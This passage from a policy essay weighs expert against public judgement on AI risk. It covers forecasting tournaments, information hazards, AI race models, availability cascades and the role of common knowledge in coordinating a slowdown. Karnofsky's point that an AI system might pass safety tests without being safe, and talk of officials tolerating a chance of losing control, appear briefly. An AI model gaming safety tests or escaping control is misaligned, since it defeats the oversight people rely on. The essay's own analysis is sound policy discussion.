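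Some evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers. *Introducing LEAP* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports that industry professionals' forecasts did not differ systematically from those of computer scientists, economists or policy professionals. However, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. Those leaders may know something the panel doesn't, they may benefit from predicting rapid progress, or they may have founded their companies because they already expected it. Industry professionals' agreement with other experts about the speed of progress is weak evidence that they are impartial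 about the safety of their own products, where they have much more to lose.

Independent researchers can still be unrepresentative of the public. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both studied existential risk, criticised their own field for being small and unlike the people it was meant to protect. They argued that its most influential work combined a particular faith in technology with a particular view about the value of the far future. These views affect even how existential risk is defined. If humanity's potential lies in settling the galaxy, a contented civilisation that never leaves Earth counts as an existential catastrophe, though most people might not see it that way. Cremer and Kemp wanted a wider range of methods and researchers, more democratic ways of judging risks, and a clearer separation between studying how humanity might die out and deciding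 what its future should be.

A narrow group can still be right, and a new field usually begins with a few people who know each other. Wider participation wouldn't reveal the probability of extinction either. But Cremer and Kemp identify a limit on deference, because accepting a field's estimates gives outsiders no reason to adopt its values.

### How well experts have forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they did no better on average than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Specialists were no more accurate in their own field than well-read people from other fields, but both groups did better than students who had read only a short briefing. Tetlock later helped to identify "superforecasters",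 people with an unusually good record on questions that resolved within months or a year or two. They can learn from their mistakes because they soon find out whether they were right, but nobody has had that kind of practice at forecasting human extinction.

Tetlock and others tried to find out what such forecasters could contribute on questions about the distant future. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, superforecasters and experts on various threats estimated risks and tried to persuade one another. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The experts were hardly a neutral sample, since about 42%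 of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, barely changed participants' minds. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. A later study by the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all of them domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. A government that wanted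 to defer to expertise would first have to choose between estimates that differ by a factor of more than 150.

The public's estimates are even less stable. In a survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's full report on its tournament, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. Someone whose answer changes that much with the format of the question doesn't have a settled estimate. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible to this effect, but the organisers had not tested them for it.

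By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. Both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd. This is good evidence that some people forecast technical developments better than others. But individual experts and superforecasters did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so a government would do better to consult a panel than a single scientist.

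Nearly everyone underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters. The experts may have done better because they knew more, or just because they tended to expect a lot from their own field. On climate technology, experts were further off than superforecasters. They had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters had expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

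Accuracy on these short-run questions had almost no correlation with views about existential risk, so the forecasters' track records are little help in deciding whose estimate of extinction risk to defer to.

### Experts and the public on the same AI questions in 2026

The institute's AI panel allows a more direct comparison, because members of the public answer some of the same questions. In April and May 2026, several of these questions used a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It measures the length of the software tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that a system completes 80% of the time. The figures below are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The first two rows are medians.

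| Question | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task completed 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which eight-hour tasks reach 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Share expecting AI's effect on the US over 20 years to be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

The three groups' forecasts on the first question differ by half an hour. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and anyone who knew that and knew it was rising could have guessed three hours without understanding much about AI. Before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already more than the public's forecast and within half an hour of the other two, with over seven months of the year left. All three groups probably guessed too low, and the experts' small advantage would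 hardly matter to a policymaker.

The forecasts for eight-hour tasks are much further apart. A straight line from 1.5 hours in April 2026 through each group's December forecast reaches eight hours in the second half of 2028 for the experts and superforecasters, and in the spring of 2029 for the public. The superforecasters' answer is close to their line, while the experts expected a modest slowdown and the public expected progress almost to stop for years. These are medians of separate questions, so possibly no individual held both views. Still, if the experts are even roughly right, the public is making the kind of systematic error that Caplan described. A voter who doesn't expect reliable eight-hour tasks until 2037 has little reason to demand rules for them before 2030.

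The groups also differed in how much they had changed their minds since the summer of 2025. The panel rates AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters had caught up with the experts' earlier average, whereas months of argument in 2022 had barely changed either group's views. The experts and superforecasters may have followed news about AI more closely than the public, as Downs would expect, but their larger changes don't show that their new ratings are more accurate.

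Nobody can tell from forecasts for 2030 or 2037 who is more accurate until the outcomes are known. The survey also didn't brief the public on AI progress before asking for their forecasts. If much of the seven-year gap exists because the public doesn't know how fast AI systems have improved, a few charts might close it, and the case for deference would be weaker than the table suggests. If the gap remained after people had seen the charts, Downs's twenty hours of reading might not be enough either.

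Expertise matters less in the table's last row, because whether an effect is "positive" depends on what people value. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how AI would affect people's ability to form meaningful relationships. About two thirds of both the experts and the public expected it to make people worse at this, compared with half of the superforecasters. A good record at predicting benchmark scores is no reason to prefer the superforecasters' answer.

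## The case that publicity makes dangerous technologies harder to govern

Some critics think that educating the public about a technology like AI can do damage even when everything the public hears is true, whereas defenders of expert judgement mostly fear that the effort will be wasted. Warnings may interest people in building the dangerous technology. Rivals may take more risks once they see how close a race is. Fear may spread and stop useful technology too, or the subject may become so partisan that few people listen to evidence. These worries are mostly about public attention, so someone can hold them and still want more people to understand the problem.

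### Warnings that advertise the danger

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) lists ways that true information can cause harm. One is the attention hazard, in which drawing attention to a potent idea causes harm even though the idea was already public. An attacker has countless methods to choose from and doesn't know which would work best. If a country's experts keep meeting to discuss defences against engineered viruses, he can infer that viruses are likely to work better than explosives. These discussions help him more if the experts have identified the country's weaknesses accurately.

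When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical knowledge make biological weapons. The announcement let outsiders ask whether the safeguards worked, but it may also have given some people ideas about what to try on a less protected model. Nobody can count those people, so it is hard to weigh the attention hazard against the benefits of the warning.

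Secrecy can attract attention too. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. His example of censorship backfiring is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Bostrom catalogues the harms of openness but does not estimate how often they outweigh its benefits.

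Warnings about AI may attract people who mean well. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and has written at length about AI risk, describes how this could happen when an advocate tries to persuade a friend that AI could soon be extremely powerful and that building it hastily could be disastrous. The friend won't worry about a weak technology, so the advocate starts with AI's power. That part is easier to understand than the danger, and the friend leaves convinced that the right country or company must build powerful AI first.

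Karnofsky calls the friend's way of thinking the competition frame. The advocate had meant to convey the caution frame, in which a furious race could leave everyone worse off, including the winner. People who adopt the competition frame often want more money for AI research and a tougher line towards foreign rivals, while those who adopt the caution frame often want the opposite. Karnofsky wrote that he had seen something like this several times, though he gave no examples. He thought national security officials were especially prone to it.

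In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, had done more than anyone else to accelerate advanced AI. According to Altman, Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped the AI company DeepMind get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been needling a critic, but he was well placed to know why OpenAI began. By July 2025 official American policy treated AI as a competition, in a plan titled *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. That is weaker evidence that warnings encourage competition, because a government has commercial and military reasons to want the lead even without such warnings.

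Karnofsky still wanted advocates to speak up. He wanted them to explain why an AI system might harm the people who build it, and how it might pass safety tests without being safe, in enough detail for listeners to defend the point in an argument. He thought a full explanation should help, but that a partial one can be worse than none, because someone who has heard only that AI is dangerous may see it as a weapon worth having.

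Developers also advertise what their systems can do, whether or not their critics do. Among their private reasons, according to Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), are that publishing helps them recruit researchers who want to build a reputation and that publicising achievements brings prestige. Once hundreds of millions of people have used a chatbot, a campaigner who stays silent about the power of AI conceals very little. Altman's claim was about a few founders at a time when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and discretion might have made a difference then. It still might for a specific capability that nobody has publicised, such as a new way to make a pathogen.

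### What racing teams learn about each other

A more formal argument concerns the competitors themselves. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

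A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability µ determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions, since dropping all precautions gains a team at most one point.

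Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost is a higher chance of disaster if it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, each team takes half of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

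Armstrong and colleagues compared this with races in which each team knows only its own capability and races in which every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
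| 2 teams, enmity 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row of the table. A team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions to compensate, whereas a team that knows nothing chooses a moderate level of safety. When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from races between teams with similar capabilities. To overtake the leader, the second team has to set its safety level below the leader's by Δ, the gap between their capabilities. This isn't worthwhile if the leader's safety level is at most Δ/e, where e is the enmity between the teams, so the leader chooses that level. With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader takes 30% of the possible precautions and runs a 70% risk of disaster. At the same enmity, a gap of 1 or more lets the leader take every precaution.

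The fourth row is an exception to the rule that more information means more danger. When rival teams dislike each other less and skill matters little, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than to know only its own.

The information in this model is about who is ahead. Every team already knows exactly how dangerous it is to cut corners, so the finding that information can increase risk doesn't apply to teaching people about the danger. That could have the opposite effect. Suppose we change the first row, where nobody knows any capability, so that both teams think cutting corners is only 80% as dangerous as it really is. Balancing gain and cost as before, each team would choose a safety level of 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the true chance of disaster would rise from 50% to 75%. Correcting their mistake would bring it back down to 50%.

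Publicity about the rewards of AI could raise the risk of disaster by attracting more competitors, which is how Karnofsky's competition frame would do harm. With an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

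Even the finding about rivals' capabilities depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to a race between two states. They called a race more "decisive" the more a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. Publishing both states' capabilities can show that they are far apart, which leads them to compete less, or that they are close, which leads them to drop precautions to win. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so public information is usually safer than private information in their model.

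The race for the atomic bomb fits this result. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute part of the hurry to American uncertainty about Germany's progress. Edward Teller, one of the physicists, feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to wait for more calculations and tests. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Accurate news about Germany's program would have removed one of the main reasons to rush.

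It is less certain that a competitor who learns it is behind will relax. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states deciding when to use a risky technology, gives the idea some support. It concludes that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state will hold back unless it catches up. But when people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race, falling behind made them more reckless. A government that found itself losing might react the same way, and publishing a league table of AI systems would then be riskier than *Safety Not Guaranteed* implies.

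### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

Competitors might want to know more about each other than their capabilities. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask what two profit-seeking firms would do if further development might permanently end both firms' profits.

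If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. If they find out slowly enough, both may race on until disaster is certain. But faster detection doesn't always help. When firms only partly trust each other to be rational, somewhat faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first, which breaks an agreement that would have held before, although even faster detection restores it.

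In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the most advanced AI gets ahead of safety research. Suppose that racing at full speed would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year, that safety research moves at half that speed, and that the risk of disaster is constant once AI is ahead. Keeping pace with safety research then leaves both firms better off than racing if that risk exceeds about 5% a year. At high enough risks, racing is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate risks, the firms may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. Holding back is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest systems for a while before releasing them.

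In both models, firms know the risk and count only their own lost profits. Real companies' estimates of the risk differ by enormous factors, and a company that believed the risk was 0.1% a year would have no commercial reason to slow down. If the true figure were 10%, wider understanding of the danger would make restraint easier, but publicity that revealed only who was ahead might not.

Bostrom sorted kinds of openness in a similar way in 2017. He thought that publishing algorithms and source code could make the final stage of a race dangerously close. If several rivals have the same code, a developer that needs six months to build controls for a finished system may have to choose between the controls and its lead. A safety method that made the system run a hundred times slower would be just as hard to adopt. He saw no such objection to sharing safety techniques, and he generally favoured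 openness about developers' goals and governance. He thought openness about capabilities had mixed effects, since it could intensify a race but would also help society prepare.

Most of what a citizen needs to know about AI risk falls into the categories Bostrom wanted developers to share. Secrecy also has a drawback that the race models leave out. Developers find out quickly if they have overestimated what a system can do, because it fails at the task, but they can overestimate its safety for much longer. Bostrom thought that outsiders might therefore contribute more to safety than to performance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes serious public debate harder. It also warns that officials afraid of falling behind could tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. If they made that choice in secret, voters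 could not object.

### Fear that feeds on itself

Publicity might also lead people to overestimate a danger. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes one way this could happen. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can recall examples of it. The more people talk about a danger, the easier it is to recall and the more plausible it seems, so they talk about it more.

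Imitation speeds this up. Some people adopt a belief because they assume that others know something, and some hide their doubts to avoid looking callous or stupid. Kuran and Sunstein called activists who deliberately set off such a process "availability entrepreneurs".

Bostrom gives an example of how imitation wastes what people know. Hundreds of fans are driving to a music festival, and vandals have damaged the signs at a junction. Each driver, relying on memory, has a two-thirds chance of choosing correctly. If the first two cars turn right, the third driver follows them, even if he remembers that the festival is to the left, and so does everyone behind him. There is a one in nine chance that the entire crowd gets lost. If thick fog had kept drivers from seeing the car in front, about two thirds of them would have arrived. The fans behind the first two cars add no information. The same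 is true of voters who copy an opinion leader, and may be true of a thousand people who repeat a fear.

One of Kuran and Sunstein's cases was Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples. In 1989 a television programme told viewers that it could give children cancer. Many people stopped buying apples, and the manufacturer withdrew Alar from use on food, although the size of the risk was in dispute. Another case was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside an old chemical dump. Alarm about it in the late 1970s helped to produce the federal clean-up law under which Breyer's New Hampshire case arose. Kuran and Sunstein wanted expert review and cost-benefit analysis to protect regulators from such surges of public alarm. They also accepted that the same process can draw attention to a real and neglected problem. It can also work in reverse, if people conclude that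 a danger must be small because nobody they know mentions it.

By late 2023 Bostrom was worried about a surge of this kind over AI. He told the website UnHerd that public attitudes were changing so fast that, if the trend continued for several years, it might lead to a permanent ban. He compared public concern to "a big wrecking ball that you can't really control". He feared that AI could become so stigmatised that nobody dared to say anything good about it, and that governments with new tools for surveillance and censorship might then make that attitude permanent. He thought this would be tragic, because he expected any really good future to require machine superintelligence at some point, and because humanity might die out from another cause, such as synthetic biology, while it waited.

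He also said that such an outcome was unlikely, and that there should still be somewhat more concern about AI than there was. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, documents how one widely shared summary announced that Bostrom regretted his focus on AI risk and now feared that a "herd mentality" would crush AI. Bostrom had said something close to each of these things, but the summary gave little hint that he wanted more concern. UnHerd gave the interview a title about AI leading to tyranny, which he had discussed only as one possibility. If news coverage can so quickly distort a careful philosopher's two-part opinion, it is fair to doubt that a mass campaign could bring the public to exactly the right level of worry.

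Mowshowitz and others who were worried about AI agreed that never building it would be a great loss, but they disagreed about how likely that was. Mowshowitz put the chance of a permanent halt at under 10%, and doubted that any attitude could stay fixed for so long. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, thought that too weak a response was far more likely than an overreaction and would be far worse. When asked to describe realistic futures in which humanity survives, he usually included some overreaction, because societies rarely get things exactly right.

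Whether more alarm is worthwhile depends on how the risk of extinction compares with the risk of a permanent ban at the time. If a campaign cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 8% and raised the chance of a permanent ban from 1% to 2%, it would be worthwhile even if the two outcomes were equally bad. But if the chance of extinction were only 1%, the campaign would have to eliminate it entirely just to offset the same increase in the chance of a ban. So people who disagree about publicity often disagree about how great the danger is.

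The AI researcher Rob Miles suggested a third possibility, that society would overreact and underreact at once, taking dramatic steps that achieved little and neglecting simple ones that would help a lot. Mowshowitz also worried that the public would focus on the wrong problems, but he took this as a reason to talk more about the right ones, since fear would grow anyway as AI improved.

Events since then have not followed the trend Bostrom described. In October 2025 a public statement signed by many scientists and public figures called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that the work could be done safely. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Amodei called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and that other company leaders, including Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, supported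 him. They also report that more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to back international work on the tools a slowdown would need. All of these people wanted a temporary delay. Bostrom could still reply that a temporary halt may continue after the reasons for it are gone, and nothing so far rules that out.

### Party loyalty and false alarms

In a 2007 essay, the economist Robin Hanson gave a different reason for avoiding publicity. He compared policy disputes to a tug-of-war, with factions pulling against each other over a few questions, such as whether to have more regulation or less. Anyone who joins a side has to overcome thousands of people pulling the other way, and probably doesn't know better than they do which direction is right. Hanson advised people who want to improve policy to pull the rope sideways, by proposing changes that neither faction has thought about.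 Few people will resist such changes, and because few have considered them, there is a better chance of finding an improvement.

An AI policy that doesn't divide the parties might be a rule that developers keep records of their safety tests for five years. A legislator from either party could vote for it without seeming disloyal. If campaigners made it famous as a first step towards stopping AI, the vote would become a test of loyalty, and the rule's merits would matter less. More knowledge wouldn't necessarily help, since well-informed partisans sometimes disagree more than ignorant ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that the Trump administration is among the critics of AI regulation who cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. An administration's supporters may adopt such a position without having thought about AI.

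Hanson's advice suits small technical reforms better than large ones. A company that would lose money from a sideways pull will notice it and resist, perhaps more successfully if the public isn't watching. And some goals can't be reached this way. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its research private by default, but in 2024 it made communicating with policymakers and the public a priority, to persuade the major powers to halt the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. It had concluded that technical research was very unlikely to make such systems safe in time, and that governments would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that the danger was extinction. It had also found people more receptive than it expected. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, put the argument in a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

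MIRI's staff knew the objections. Bensinger had called trying to mobilise the public on a fast-changing technical subject "a bit of a last-resort desperation move" and said the results would be hard to predict or steer. The strategy makes sense for people who think catastrophe is otherwise almost certain, because they have little to lose if the campaign backfires. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and is close to getting an inspection law passed quietly has much more to lose.

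Even a campaign that avoids party politics can come too early. In 2023, when leading AI scientists and company heads were publicly warning of extinction, a researcher who shared their concern cautioned that the outreach might have succeeded too soon. If dangerous AI was still more than ten years away, he argued, the public would spend those years seeing useful products and ordinary harms. By 2028 the warnings might look silly, and politicians who had staked their reputations on them would be reluctant to do so again as the real danger approached. He advised campaigners to say openly that nobody knew the timing, and to work with people concerned about AI's existing harms.

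Others answered that AI would keep improving so visibly that nobody would think the warnings foolish. A sceptic replied that visible improvement could just as easily reassure people, because if AI systems grew more useful and better behaved, most users would see the benefits every day without ever seeing the predicted catastrophe. Bostrom had earlier identified a related hazard, that able scientists may avoid a subject once it attracts cranks, for fear of being taken for cranks.

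The calls to slow down in September 2026 suggest that early warnings about AI had not discredited later ones, at least among scientists and company leaders. For a while they seemed to have done so, and sooner than predicted. The international meeting that Britain held in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit became the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where the US vice-president, JD Vance, said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". But the United States had changed governments in between, and Vance's party had its own reasons to oppose regulation, so his speech is poor evidence that the warnings had lost credibility. The critics whom Fudenberg and Koh cite, including the writer Cory Doctorow, warned that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of the leading companies. Those companies will find that suspicion harder to answer than a charge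 of crying wolf, since a firm that sincerely fears its own technology could ask for the same law as a firm that wants to shut out competitors.

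## The case that public understanding makes coordination and accountability possible

A company that sincerely fears its own technology may keep building it because stopping alone would let a rival take the lead. Learning more about the danger doesn't solve this problem, because the company still lacks confidence that the others would stop too. Some people value public understanding mainly because it could help with problems like this, without claiming that crowds know more than experts. They think that some good decisions work only if many people act together or consent, and that people will do neither if each supposes that the rest haven't noticed the problem.

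### Knowing what other people know

*Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2001) describes coordination problems, in which each person wants to take part in a joint action only if others do. In one example, two colleagues, here called Ann and Ben, are standing far apart on a crowded bus when a friend on the pavement shouts an invitation to a drink. Each would like to go, but only with the other. If Ann can't see whether Ben heard, she stays on the bus. She may stay on even if she sees him look up, because he may not know that she heard. If their eyes meet, the invitation becomes common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other knows about it, and they get off.

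Chwe argues that rallies, ceremonies and very popular broadcasts have the same effect on large groups. In 1984 Apple advertised its new Macintosh during the Super Bowl, the most popular regular television programme of the year in the United States. The computer was incompatible with existing ones, so it was worth buying only if many other people bought it. Viewers learned about the Macintosh and also that millions of others had just heard about it.

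Now suppose an AI company is deciding whether to join a slowdown, with these invented payoffs:

| | Others join | Others don't join |
|---|---|---|
| The company joins | 4 | −6 |
| The company stays out | 0 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the others join, the company's expected payoff from joining is 4p − 6(1 − p), or 10p − 6. Joining is better than staying out only if p is above 60%. A company that thinks the chance is 50% expects to lose 1 by joining, so it stays out, even though it would most prefer a joint slowdown.

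Private reassurance may not be enough. If a go-between quietly tells each of two such companies that the other would like to slow down, the first learns that the second is willing. But the second will slow down only if it expects the first to do the same. If the first thinks there is only a 50% chance that the go-between has spoken to the second, it keeps racing. The second may reason the same way, and then neither slows down. An announcement to both at once would remove that doubt. They would still need to agree on a date and a plan, because a company that expects the other to keep racing is still better off racing too.

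Understanding the danger also helps by changing the payoffs. If both companies learned that the technology was more dangerous than they had thought, so that a joint slowdown was worth 9 instead of 4, each would join whenever it thought the other was more than 40% likely to join.

But companies may not face a coordination problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls their situation a prisoner's dilemma, a harder problem in which each company does better by staying out of a slowdown, whatever the others do. The table becomes a prisoner's dilemma if a company that stays out while the others join earns 5 instead of 0. Even a company that is certain the others will join then prefers to stay out, so common knowledge doesn't help.

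A penalty of 5 for racing while others hold back would restore the original table. But somebody has to impose the penalty, and Chwe points out that people usually want to join in punishing others only if enough people join them. A legislator may vote for penalties only if she expects enough colleagues to do the same, while those colleagues wait for a sign that voters care. So even if the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, the public and its representatives may face a coordination problem in solving it.

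### Majorities that feel like minorities

People often misjudge what others think, which social psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Chwe cites a 1972 survey in which 15% of white Americans favoured racial segregation, but 72% believed that most white people in their area favoured it. Local differences can't fully explain this gap, because with 15% support nationally, no more than 30% of white Americans could have lived in areas where most white people favoured segregation. Some respondents may have hidden their own support for segregation, which would make the true gap smaller.

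*Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) reports a survey of a representative sample of 6,119 Americans. Between 66% and 80% supported major climate policies, but 80–90% of respondents underestimated that support. The average estimate was too low by nearly half, so a 70% majority would look like a minority of just under 40%.

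Suppose 70% of voters want a law requiring safety tests for AI systems, but each of them thinks that only 38% do. If we use the payoffs in the table and treat the share of supporters as the chance that others will act, a worried voter expects to lose 2.2 by campaigning and stays at home. If a widely reported poll gives the true figure, the same voter expects to gain 1, so campaigning becomes worthwhile even though nobody has changed their mind about AI.

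The poll might still fail, because supporting a law is easier than campaigning for it. If only four supporters in five would act, the chance falls to 56%, below the 60% needed. A public pledge is better evidence of what people will do. In *Elevating Common Knowledge*, Chwe (2015) retells political scientist Gerry Mackie's explanation of how Chinese families stopped binding their daughters' feet. A family that stopped alone risked leaving its daughter unable to marry. Members of anti-footbinding societies therefore pledged in public not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Footbinding had lasted more than 1,000 years but collapsed within a generation.

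Chwe also describes an experiment by Eric Arias that comes close to separating the effect of publicity from that of information. Arias tested a radio-style soap opera against domestic violence in a rural community in Oaxaca, Mexico. It had no significant effect on the attitudes of people who listened to it on CD at home, but it did when people heard it over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings. This is good evidence for Chwe's theory, but it comes from one small community, where people who had heard the programme together could also discuss it afterwards. A national poll on AI that most people never see lacks publicity, as the CD did.

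Evidence about AI is less direct. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, nearly three quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, yet half expected developers to build expert-level AI with minimal safeguards. Pluralistic ignorance would produce this combination, but the survey didn't ask people what they thought other Americans wanted. Respondents may already know that most people agree with them and still expect companies to go ahead. In that case, making the majority more visible wouldn't reassure them unless they also had a reason to think that somebody would listen.

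### When outsiders can follow what happens

The accountability argument is that companies and officials behave differently when outsiders can follow what they do. In an example from Chwe's book, Egyptians rioted in 1977 when President Anwar el-Sadat tried to raise the price of bread. The government later saved money by gradually making the loaves smaller and quietly replacing some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Each customer might notice a smaller loaf without knowing whether anyone else had. The threat of public anger restrained the government on price, which everyone could see, but also gave it a reason to economise on things that were harder to follow.

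An AI company could do something similar with its safety tests. It would face an outcry if it announced that it was abolishing them, but it might avoid one by cutting the testing period from eight weeks to six and then to three, and recording each change deep in a technical document. An outsider would have to know what the tests were for to see that the results of three weeks' testing mattered more than the company's assurance that it still ran the tests.

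Publishing information and helping people understand it therefore work best together. Suppose skipping a test saves a company $10 million, and inspectors have a 50% chance of finding out and reporting it. If customers and legislators then recognise that the test was important, their reaction will cost the company $100 million. With a 10% chance that they will, the company's expected loss is only $5 million, so skipping the test pays. Raising that chance to 40% raises the expected loss to $20 million. Better inspection alone would not be enough, because catching every violation would raise the expected loss only to $10 million, the same amount the company saves. These figures are invented too, but they show why Lippmann's attentive few may need a wider public that understands what they report.

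Some employees of AI companies also think that outsiders know too little. Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI, has said that democratic decisions about the pace of AI are impossible unless the public and policymakers have the information they need. He wants more openness about how companies train their most capable systems and use them internally. His colleague Brandon Houghton warns that if rules cover only released systems, companies may keep their most advanced ones for private use, without independent scrutiny.

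### Who decides what the risk is

People may also have a claim to take part in a decision because they will have to live with it. In *Technologies of Humility* (2003), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and public policy, gave an influential account of what the public can contribute. She used "technologies" to mean methods of making decisions. She thought governments relied too much on methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis, which give precise answers about what analysts can measure and draw attention away from the rest. She wanted governments also to ask how people frame a problem, who is vulnerable, who gains and loses, and how a society learns from experience. Ordinary people can often help answer these questions without technical training.

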